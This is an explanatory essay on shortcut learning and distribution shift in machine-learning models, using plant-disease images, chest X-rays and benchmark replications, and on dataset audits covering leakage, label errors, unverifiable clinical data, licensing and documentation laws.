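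Accuracy also falls when models trained on field photographs are tested on other data, evidently because field photographs have regular patterns of their own. *Analysis of Learned Features and Framework for Potato Disease Detection* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Rameshan, 2023) describes earlier experiments with three sets of potato leaf images: photographs from Indian plantations, the same kind of photographs with the background removed, and laboratory images from PlantVillage. Models trained on each set averaged about 90% on held-out images from that set but less than 50% on the other sets, even though there were only three possible answers.

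### How a capture routine becomes a shortcut

When a photographer shoots one disease mostly on cloudy days, the tint of the light predicts the label in both the training and test photographs. Training strengthens features that reduce the error, and the tint is easy to learn because it affects every pixel, while the disease may cover only a few. On a farm, the tint depends on the weather and the phone, so a model that relies on it gives more or less arbitrary answers.

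A network trained on PlantVillage has many opportunities to learn how the images were collected. According to *A Survey of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the photographers worked in strong sunlight, cloud and shade. Mohanty and colleagues also found very strong colour casts in some subsets of the images. They worried that their network was learning these differences, so they also trained it on leaves with the background removed and the casts corrected. Removing the background did not solve the problem, because a model trained on these cleaned images scored 31.4% on the first outside set. Held-out accuracy had barely changed, from 99.35% to 99.24%, which on its own might suggest that the network had been relying on the leaf all along.

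Noyan measured how accurately a model could identify crops and diseases from the backgrounds of PlantVillage photographs alone. He reduced each photograph to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the midpoints of the sides, which contain essentially no information about disease. He trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on 80% of these inputs. It correctly identified the crop and disease in 49.0% of the rest, compared with 2.6% expected from guessing. The same procedure on MNIST, a collection of centred handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

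The result is striking, but two details weaken it a little. Noyan split the photographs at random, so pictures of the same leaf on the same sheet could appear in both the training and test sets, which probably inflated the score. PlantVillage's classes are also unequal in size, and always guessing the largest would score about 10%. That is still far below 49%, but it matters for his second experiment, which predicted the class from only the blurriness of each image. Accuracy was 11.7% with whole images and 10.0% with the background removed. Noyan concludes that removing the background does not eliminate the bias. This is plausible, since a camera affects leaf and sheet alike, but scores so close to 10% are weak evidence for it.

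The eight-pixel experiment also shows only that a shortcut was available, not whether a given network uses it. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) tested that more directly in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*. They trained a network on a 15-class version of PlantVillage, using equal shares of original photographs, leaves on black backgrounds, and leaves on random backgrounds. It scored 98.97% on original test images, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. They compare the last figure with a chance level of 6.7%, but always guessing the largest class would score nearly 16%. Some of the accuracy above that may come from the outline of the leaf, which their masking left visible. This network seems to rely mainly on the leaf, though a leaf photographed under the lighting typical of one disease's images still shows that lighting after the background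 is removed.

Ho-Lam and Nguyen applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced an answer, to networks trained in the ordinary way. In each PlantDoc example they display, more than 80% of the highlighting fell outside the leaf, even where the answer was correct. They present this as a qualitative diagnostic, and it covers only a few images. Gupta and colleagues measured how much of the highlighted area fell on disease spots across whole datasets. For the model trained on plantation photographs, the share was only 13% in images of early blight and 11% in images of late blight.

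They then had people draw boxes around disease spots and healthy leaves in the plantation photographs, and trained a detector to find these regions before naming the disease. It scored 96.95% on other plantation photographs and 84.76% on PlantVillage's potato leaves, far better than the earlier models. Gupta and colleagues say this proves that the classifier is independent of the conditions of capture, but that claim is too strong. The score still fell by 12 points, and the model was trained on cluttered images and tested on clean ones, while a laboratory-trained app would face the reverse. Still, the result suggests that labeling the relevant regions of an image can remove much of a shortcut's effect.

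### Identifying the hospital from a chest X-ray

Medical images also contain traces of the hospital where they were taken. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

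A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two sites combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on Indiana images. The combined score can exceed both single-site scores because AUROC compares random pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, and in the combined set the two can come from different hospitals. Across the two sites, 91.5% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of those without came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs look like, therefore orders $0.915\times0.799=73\%$ of pairs correctly. Another 25% of pairs come from a single hospital and count as ties, which score half. That gives an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

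A network can use the rule only if it can identify the hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. To find out how, they mapped which regions of an image influenced its predictions. These included the small letters that radiographers place in a corner to mark left or right.

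They then tested whether differences in disease rates encourage this shortcut. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH, 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets were designed to differ only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network did about equally well on new images from the two hospitals and on images from Indiana. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. Because only the division of cases varied, this is good evidence that the imbalance caused the change, and more convincing than the simple comparison between hospitals.

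Networks trained on images from NIH or Mount Sinai alone did significantly worse at the other hospital, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Two of the sites labeled their images with different text-reading programs and the third did so by hand, so some of the drops in performance may reflect disagreement over what counts as pneumonia.

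The pandemic produced a more extreme version of the problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) replicated a common way of building training data at the time, combining 408 images of COVID-19 patients from publications and websites with more than 112,000 images without the disease from NIH. Because all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another, any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The network did very well on held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

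DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap, so excessive complexity was not the cause. The gap also persisted when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, which makes a change in the meaning of the label less likely. They then looked for the shortcut in three ways:

- Saliency maps, which resemble Grad-CAM, often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and image edges, though sometimes also the lungs.
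- They trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. These networks altered the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but they also frequently added or removed the markers.
- They edited the X-rays by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of an image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

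The edits are the strongest of the three because they change one feature and leave the patient's lungs unchanged. *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* reports an even clearer demonstration, using a network that learned to separate COVID-19 images from normal images that came from one collection. When the researchers replaced the normal test images with ones from another collection, the network's sensitivity was 0.96 but its specificity was 0.00, meaning it classified practically every healthy patient as infected.

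Collecting both classes from the same region did not prevent the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second network on Valencian X-rays with and without COVID-19, and it too did well on held-out images and poorly on the other dataset. They also warn that a model can pass an external test by using a shortcut that exists at both sites. For example, if COVID-19 patients are more often men at both hospitals, a network that detects sex from an X-ray will score above chance at each.

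### Benchmarks that repeat the collection

Accuracy can fall on newly collected data even for models trained on a million everyday photographs, not only in specialised subjects with small datasets, such as leaf diseases and X-rays. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the standard collection for such models, which has 1,000 classes of object. They followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could and called the new set ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

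Much of that fall came from a subtle flaw in the copying. The researchers showed candidate images to paid annotators and recorded how many agreed that each image contained the named object. To match the original's difficulty, they then chose new images with agreement rates similar to those of the old ones. But agreement rates from a few annotators are noisy, and the candidates were on average less clear than the original images. Some unclear images got through because their few annotators happened to agree, so the new set was harder than its agreement rates implied. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, corrected for this and estimated that only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Even a replication that seems faithful can therefore introduce a shift, which is a good reason to be cautious about small gaps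 between datasets.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately changes how images are collected. Crowd workers photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions that randomized the room, the angle and the object's orientation. A chair might lie on its side on a bathroom floor, so a model could not rely on chairs usually being photographed upright in living rooms. The dataset contains 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet itself.

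These changes are still artificial in a sense, because no user had asked a system to identify a chair on a bathroom floor. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) instead collects ten datasets in which the shift resembles one that a real system would face. One contains microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals. A standard model trained on images from three of the hospitals detected tumours with 93.2% accuracy in new images from those hospitals and 70.3% in images from another. A second dataset uses satellite images up to 2013 for training and images from 2016 onwards for testing. Accuracy on the later images was 53% overall but 32% in Africa, the worst region. Where the data allowed, Koh and colleagues also trained models on examples from the target setting, to check whether accuracy fell because of the shift or because the test set was harder. Training methods designed for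 robustness did not consistently beat ordinary training.

### What web-scale training has changed

These benchmarks date from 2019 to 2021, and most of the models tested on them had been trained on one curated dataset. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which it had trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible answers, so it needs no labelled ImageNet photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares CLIP with ResNet-101, a conventional network with the same ImageNet accuracy. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a more recent Meta model of the same general kind.

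| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 76.2% | 64.3% | 32.6% |
| CLIP, largest version | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

ObjectNet offers fewer possible answers than ImageNet, so the columns are not directly comparable, but the improvement down the last column is very large. Copies of the test images in the web data do not explain this improvement. Radford and colleagues searched for near-duplicates in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

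A looser kind of overlap may explain more of it. Many robustness tests for ImageNet models use drawings, paintings and sculptures of familiar objects, which are new to a network trained on photographs, but the web is full of drawings that a network trained on web images may have seen. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed the training images that most resembled the test images, until the rest were no closer to them than ImageNet's own training set is (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2024). A retrained CLIP still did well overall. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues then removed whole styles (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025). CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the researchers conclude that web-scale training gives an illusion of generalising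 to new domains.

"Illusion" is perhaps a little harsh from a user's point of view. Whether a system generalised from photographs or learned from other drawings makes no difference to someone who just wants it to recognise drawings. The distinction matters when the inputs are unlike anything common on the web, as they often are with crop diseases, X-ray machines and factory parts.

In *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition*, Ye, Zhou and Zou (2026) tested a large version of CLIP without any extra training. It scored 33.1% on the laboratory photographs in PlantVillage, which has 38 classes, and 45.4% on the natural images in PlantDoc, which has 21. The score was lower on the laboratory photographs, which is unusual, but PlantDoc's smaller number of classes must account for some of the difference. They then adapted CLIP with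 16 PlantVillage photographs per class. Their best method reached 93.2% on PlantVillage, a gain of 60 points, and 57.0% on PlantDoc, a gain of about 12.

That 57.0% is roughly double the score of Ho-Lam and Nguyen's best network, but the comparison is loose because the two tests use different classes and images. The figure is also an average over very different crops. The adapted model scored 40.7% on PlantDoc's eight tomato classes and 74.6% on the other 13.

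Ye and colleagues found no near-duplicates between PlantVillage and PlantDoc. However, *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) points out that PlantDoc's images were scraped from the internet. CLIP was also trained on internet data, which may have included some of the same pictures or others from the same websites. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts* includes a dataset that avoids most of this risk, made up of video frames that a robot recorded in fields and that researchers share only privately. Closed data makes results harder to check, but it is becoming the only way to be fairly sure that a web-trained model was not trained on the test data.

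*SAGE* (2026) finds that frontier vision-language models still struggle to tell similar plant diseases apart, and attributes this to a lack of structured knowledge about the symptoms on each crop. To address this, it supplies reference images and sourced descriptions of symptoms during diagnosis, without retraining the model.

An easier remedy may be to label a few photographs from the place where the model will be used. Ye and colleagues report that unadapted CLIP scored 32.5% on a five-class collection of cassava leaves photographed in fields. After adaptation with 16 field photographs per class, 80 in total, it scored 79.3%. The test photographs came from the same collection, so this is internal validation, and accuracy on another farm could be much lower. Still, the 47-point gain was much larger than the 12 points that 16 laboratory photographs per class added on PlantDoc.

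### Equal scores on held-out data, unequal scores elsewhere

A developer who has only laboratory data usually trains several models and picks the one with the best held-out score. According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), this procedure has a weakness because large networks can fit the same training data in many ways, and the data does not determine which one training will find. One network may rely on lesions and another on the tint of the background, yet both score the same on laboratory photographs because the two features occur together there.

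In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, but their accuracy varied considerably more on stress tests such as pixelated images. Similarly, ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease equally well on standard test images differed in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A developer could not have used the held-out scores to decide which of the ten to install. The same effect appears with the lymph-node images in WILDS, where accuracy at the new hospital varied by several points between runs of the same method.

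However, held-out accuracy is often a good guide to accuracy elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracy on development data against their accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets, including ImageNetV2 and the satellite images in WILDS, the points lay close to a straight line after the researchers rescaled the accuracies. Models that were more accurate on the development data were usually more accurate on the shifted data too, though nearly all of them did worse on the shifted data than on the development data.

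The two findings are compatible because the line describes models whose held-out accuracy ranges from poor to excellent, while D'Amour and colleagues compare models with nearly the same held-out accuracy. Raising laboratory accuracy from 70% to 90% will probably help in the field, but choosing a model that scores 99.7% over one that scores 99.5% may not, because random variation between training runs can easily outweigh such a small difference.

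The line also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found little correlation for the lymph-node images and for some kinds of artificial noise. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained models to rely on different features. They found cases in which models with higher held-out scores had lower scores on shifted data, and argue that earlier studies missed such cases partly because their models were too alike. This pattern is expected when there is a strong shortcut, because a model that doesn't use the shortcut is less accurate in the laboratory but more accurate in the field.

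The leaf experiments may contain an example. Ye and colleagues compared ten ways of adapting CLIP with PlantVillage photographs. KgCoOp, which is designed to keep the model close to the original CLIP, had the lowest PlantVillage score, 57.0%, and scored 53.6% on PlantDoc. PLOT++, which adapts CLIP more freely, scored 85.7% on PlantVillage but only 47.8% on PlantDoc, barely better than CLIP with no adaptation. A developer choosing between these two by their laboratory results would have picked the one that did worse on PlantDoc. However, the two best methods on PlantVillage were also the two best on PlantDoc, so the relation doesn't reverse throughout.

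### Tables of records

Almost all of this evidence concerns images, where the correct answer seldom changes from place to place. A leaf with rust has rust in any country, and mostly the light, the camera and the background vary. Banks, insurers and public agencies tend to use tables of records, which leave out much of what determines the outcome.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a set of tests to find out which kinds of shift occur in tabular data, using five datasets and more than 86,000 model configurations. In one test, a model trained on California census records to predict whether a person earns more than a set amount is applied to people in Puerto Rico. Part of the loss in accuracy could come from a different mix of ages, jobs and education. But people with the same age, job and education are also less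 likely to earn that amount in Puerto Rico, which is a concept shift relative to the model's inputs.

Liu and colleagues compared the model's errors on the kinds of people who occur in both places. An increase in error within that shared group can't come from a different mix of people, so it must come from a change in the relation between the records and the outcome, which is called concept shift. Concept shift was the main cause of lost accuracy in most of the cases they examined. Where it was strong, the correlation between laboratory and field accuracy also broke down. They used only five datasets and chose several of them because geography or time was likely to matter, so their results can't establish how common concept shift is in general.

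The finding is still a problem for the many methods that try to make models robust by reweighting the training data or preparing for the worst mix of inputs. Most of these methods assume that the relation between input and answer stays the same, and in WhyShift they did not reliably beat ordinary models. Liu and colleagues suggest using the same comparison to find the groups for which the relation has changed most, and then collecting labels or missing variables for those groups. For the income model, that would mean finding out why clerks' pay differs between Puerto Rico and California, which more records from California could not reveal.

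## Audits of where training data came from

To find out how a model copes with new data, researchers need a second dataset. An audit can begin with just one. The auditor examines the dataset, and often the papers and code that use it, to learn where the examples came from and whether the reported scores deserve trust. Most audits use some combination of four checks:

- The auditor traces files or records back to the hospital, website or older dataset they came from. Sometimes the trail ends at an upload page that names no source.
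- A search for duplicates starts with exact copies, which a computer can find by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Cropping or recompressing an image changes its checksum, so auditors also compare how the images look.
- Fresh annotators read some of the cases again, and the auditor counts how often they disagree with the recorded labels.
- The auditor follows the data through the developers' code to look for leakage, which occurs when a model benefits in a test from information that it would not have in real use.

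Undetected duplicates can raise a score considerably. Suppose 30% of the test images also appear in the training set and the model has memorised them. If it correctly classifies 70% of new images, its test score will be $0.30\times100\%+0.70\times70\%=79\%$.

### COVID-19 scans

In 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues published one of the best-known audits, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. They looked for papers from January to early October 2020 that described models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. According to Healthcare in Europe, they found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening, and reviewed the 62 that then passed a quality screening. They judged none of the 62 models fit for clinical use.

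The University of Cambridge, which led the review, counts more than 300 unsuitable models. That figure apparently includes papers that failed the quality screening, which the reviewers examined in less depth. The reviewers also judged the models as their developers reported them, so some may have worked even though a hospital could not have learned that from the papers.

Many of the problems began with the data. Doctors were collecting and sharing scans while treating patients, and developers had few other public sources. Derek Driggs, one of the reviewers, described the results to MIT Technology Review (2021) as "Frankenstein" datasets, spliced together from several sources and sometimes containing duplicates. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, adds that these datasets were given a new identity, which makes the duplicates hard to notice. For example, one team might publish a collection of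 scans, and a second team might merge it with others under a new name. A developer who trains on the first collection and tests on the second may believe this is external validation, although the model has already seen many of the test scans.

Merging datasets can also put different kinds of people in the positive and negative groups. Developers trained some models on scans of adults with COVID-19 and children without it. According to Healthcare in Europe, such a model was useful only for telling children from adults. Searching for duplicates or rechecking the labels would not expose this problem, since every scan may be unique and every label correct. An auditor has to trace the scans of patients without COVID-19 to their source and find out how old the patients were. The shortcuts that DeGrave and colleagues found in X-ray models also arose partly from taking positive and negative images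 from separate datasets.

### Patient records of unknown origin

The pandemic excuses some of this haste, but a recent audit found similar problems in research on stroke and diabetes. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two large tables of patient data on Kaggle, a site where users share datasets. They applied nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models. Neither dataset came with any information on when, where, why or how it was collected. QUT (2026), Gibson's university, gives the score as 0 out of 9.

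Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models from these two datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited another, and 86 review articles cited the models. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, developers had built 11 other models into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles.

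The contents of the datasets are suspicious too. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the datasets contain thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Real medical records usually have many gaps, because doctors order only the tests they think a patient needs. The studies also give different sources for the stroke data. Two mention clinics in Bangladesh, another mentions clinical volunteers, and another mentions health records from the consultancy McKinsey.

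Gibson and colleagues say only that they could not verify that either dataset is authentic, and none of this proves that someone invented the data. But whether the data are invented or just unverifiable hardly matters to a clinician, because a held-out test measures a model's performance only on data from the same source, and here nobody can say what that source is. Even if the patients are real, a hospital cannot check whether they resemble its own.

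The audit does not measure harm to patients. The evidence of clinical use seems to come largely from statements in the articles. Retraction Watch describes one article with a statement that a hospital in Indonesia would use the model, one with a claim of a successful stroke diagnosis, and one whose researchers said they were deploying their model in a heart clinic. Gibson and colleagues chose the two datasets because their origins were unclear and many studies used them, so the audit can't show what share of all clinical models rely on such data.

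A dataset can gain credibility through repeated use. When critics challenged one article, an author replied by citing 25 others that had used the same data. The journal later retracted the article because its authors could not provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy. By July 2026, according to QUT, journals had retracted seven articles based on the two datasets. The 86 reviews are harder to fix because a reader who finds a model in a review will rarely check where the original data came from.

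Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its community to report provenance and that the datasets do not violate its terms. It defended sharing synthetic data as legitimate for benchmarking and development, but not as primary evidence for medical decisions. This distinction is reasonable, but users can apply it only if the download page identifies the synthetic data.

Basic checks can sometimes reveal problems with a dataset. Gibson and his supervisor, Adrian Barnett, also examined a set of face images used in a December 2025 article on detecting strokes in real time. The uploader described the set as 1,024 images of different patients. Reverse image searches, which find other copies of a picture online, turned up several photographs of film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, and many people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not caused by a stroke.

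### Leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews that had found errors in scientific papers using machine learning. The reviews covered 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and leakage occurred in every field. The paper divides leakage into eight types in three groups.

The first group of errors comes from failing to keep training and test data apart. Some researchers use no separate test set, and others leave duplicates on both sides of the split. Subtler errors occur when researchers process the whole dataset before splitting it. If they copy rare cases to balance the classes, for example, copies of one patient can end up in both training and test data. Choosing features before the split is just as risky. If 50 patients each have 10,000 meaningless measurements, a few of those measurements will match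 the outcome well by luck. If a researcher uses all 50 patients to pick those few and then sets ten patients aside as a test, the chosen measurements will happen to work for those ten.

In the second group, a model uses a feature it should not have. One model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether a patient was taking drugs for it. The model would score very well in a test, but a doctor wants the prediction before anyone has diagnosed the condition and prescribed the drugs.

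The third group covers test sets that do not match the scientific claim. Researchers may claim that a model predicts gene mutations in new patients but test it on more samples from patients in the training set. They may also test a model on events that happened before some of those in its training data. Kapoor and Narayanan include biased sampling in this group too, as in a study of autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

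This last group defines leakage more broadly than usual. They count a test on one hospital's patients as leakage if the researchers claim that the model works at other hospitals, and they cite the pneumonia experiments of Zech and colleagues as an example. Many researchers would call that distribution shift and keep "leakage" for contaminated tests. The distinction matters because a developer can often fix a contaminated test by splitting the same data properly, but needs data from other hospitals to test whether the model works there.

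By May 2024, the running list on the website of Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* project had grown to 41 reviews, covering 30 fields and 648 affected papers. These totals depend on how many fields someone has reviewed, so their growth does not show that leakage is becoming more common. The proportion of affected papers varies widely between reviews. One review of legal research found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers, while a review of neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. The list gives 16 of 62 for Roberts and colleagues' review. The reviewed papers are not random samples of research, so averaging the proportions would mean little. The totals are probably too low even for the fields on the list, because most reviewers read only the papers and leakage often occurs in the code.

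Kapoor and Narayanan examined code themselves in a study of civil war prediction. Several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, an older and simpler method. All four papers that made this comparison contained leakage. In one, researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which can carry information from one to the other. Another used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression. According to Princeton University, readers could not have caught any of these errors from the papers alone.

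A contaminated test hides how good a model is, so a developer may release a weak model or pass over a simpler one that works equally well. The contamination does not necessarily make the model worse. A model that relies on an illegitimate feature has a further problem, because the feature may be blank or meaningless when the model is in use.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Test results also depend on whether the test's labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Checking every example by hand would have cost too much, so they first used a model to find suspicious ones. The model predicted the label of each example without having trained on it. The researchers compared these predictions with the recorded labels to estimate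 how often people confuse each pair of classes, then flagged the examples where the model most strongly predicted a different label.

The researchers showed each flagged example to five crowd workers, except in the two largest collections, where they used a random sample of the flagged examples. The workers saw the recorded label and the model's suggestion and could choose either, both or neither. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three workers chose the recorded label, either alone or together with the model's suggestion. On average, this process confirmed 51% of the flagged examples as errors.

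The researchers estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across the ten datasets. The rate ranges from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. For ImageNet it is about 6%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images. These are lower bounds, since nobody rechecked the examples that the model did not flag.

Some of the ImageNet errors have no obvious correction. In about half of them, 1,428 images, most workers agreed on the model's suggested label. In another 597 they thought both labels applied, and in the rest they chose neither or could not agree. The workers were not specialists, and seeing the model's suggestion may have influenced them. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that corrections were occasionally wrong even when all five workers agreed.

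Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of everyday images, which is reassuring for choosing between models. On the mislabelled images, however, larger models matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often. This can happen because people make systematic mistakes, such as confusing tigers with cheetahs far more often than with CD players. If the same mistakes appear in the training and test data, a model that learns them scores higher.

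Northcutt and colleagues then varied the share of mislabelled examples to see when the ranking of models would change. On ImageNet, a 6% increase in the prevalence of mislabelled examples was enough for a small network, ResNet-18, to outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A developer using the original labels would still have picked ResNet-50. This matters most to companies that use their own data, which is often noisier than benchmark data. They can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong model by rechecking the test set's labels before comparing models.

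Language model benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts recheck questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, so the overall error rate is little help in judging how far to trust a score in one subject.

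### How collection problems travel downstream

Audits find errors after they have entered a dataset. To learn how errors get there, Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners for *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. The practitioners worked in areas such as health, farming and conservation in India, the United States and several African countries, and 92% of them had experienced at least one "data cascade", the researchers' term for a data problem whose effects build up through later stages of a project.

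A cascade typically starts with a mundane problem. One practitioner explained that a drop of oil or water can blur a medical image, and a model may then mistake the blur for cancer. If the development images were all clean, no held-out test will reveal this. Problems with equipment or surroundings were the most common trigger, affecting about 55% of the practitioners. They could take two or three years to appear, usually once the system was in use, and by then the people who collected the data may have left the project.

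Poor documentation between organisations caused problems for about a fifth of the practitioners. In one robotics project, collaborators changed the structure of the records without understanding the context, and the team lost four months of medical data. Sambasivan and colleagues also found that practitioners had little incentive to prevent such problems, because employers and journals reward work on models more than work on data.

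The interviews can't establish how often AI projects fail because of data, since they record what practitioners remembered and interpreted as a cascade. The 92% figure applies only to these 53 people. The study adds to the audits by explaining why errors survive for so long. Each team receives a dataset that looks finished, and the team has neither the records it would need to re-examine the data nor much reason to do so.

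### Licences, sources and access to the web

Training data for language models also raises the question of whether developers may use it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers and lawyers led by Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 public text datasets back to their creators and original terms. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) reports that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets and that more than half of the licences listed were wrong. The mistakes often made a dataset look freer to use than its creators intended.

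A later audit by the group, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. A developer who reads only the dataset's own licence would miss most of these restrictions. The audit also found that, since 2019, creators of training data increasingly drew on web crawls, synthetic data and social media, above all YouTube. The number of languages and countries in the data grew, but their relative representation had not significantly improved since 2013.

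Besides the legal issues raised by the licence findings, the concentration of sources matters for reliability. A speech recogniser trained mostly on YouTube learns from many recordings of people addressing an audience and perhaps few of people speaking unclearly to a pharmacist.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three major training collections. Many sites have a file called robots.txt, which asks automated crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. Between 2023 and 2024, site owners added restrictions that put more than 5% of all the text in C4, a large collection of web pages, fully off limits to crawlers. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was over 28%. These restrictions work only if developers obey them, because robots.txt has no technical means of blocking a crawler.

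If developers do obey the restrictions, the remaining data may become older, less varied and less like the material that users ask about. Fan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by training language models with and without the restricted sites. Respecting the restrictions made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding major publishers lowered performance in specialised areas such as biomedical research. The restrictions therefore seem to reduce reliability only in some specialised areas, at least for those in place by early 2025.

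### Documentation formats and disclosure laws

Much of an auditor's work is reconstructing facts that someone knew when the dataset was created. Researchers, companies and legislators have therefore asked the people who create or use datasets to record them.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed an influential format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why and how they made it. Software can't easily read such answers, so MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, released a machine-readable format called Croissant in 2024. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published provenance standards for businesses that buy and exchange data. California and the European Union require some disclosure from developers of generative or general-purpose AI.

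| Measure | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution, maintenance | Voluntary |
| Croissant | Description, licence, files and structure of a dataset, with an optional extension for collection and labelling | Voluntary in general; the NeurIPS conference has required it for new datasets since 2025 |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Source, history and permitted use of a dataset | Voluntary; first full version in 2024 |
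| California's AB 2013 | Summary of the sources, size, type and dates of training data, how developers cleaned it, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic data | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU public summary of training content | Main datasets, crawled web domains, user data and synthetic data, and steps to respect copyright | Applies to new models since August 2025 and to older ones from August 2027 |

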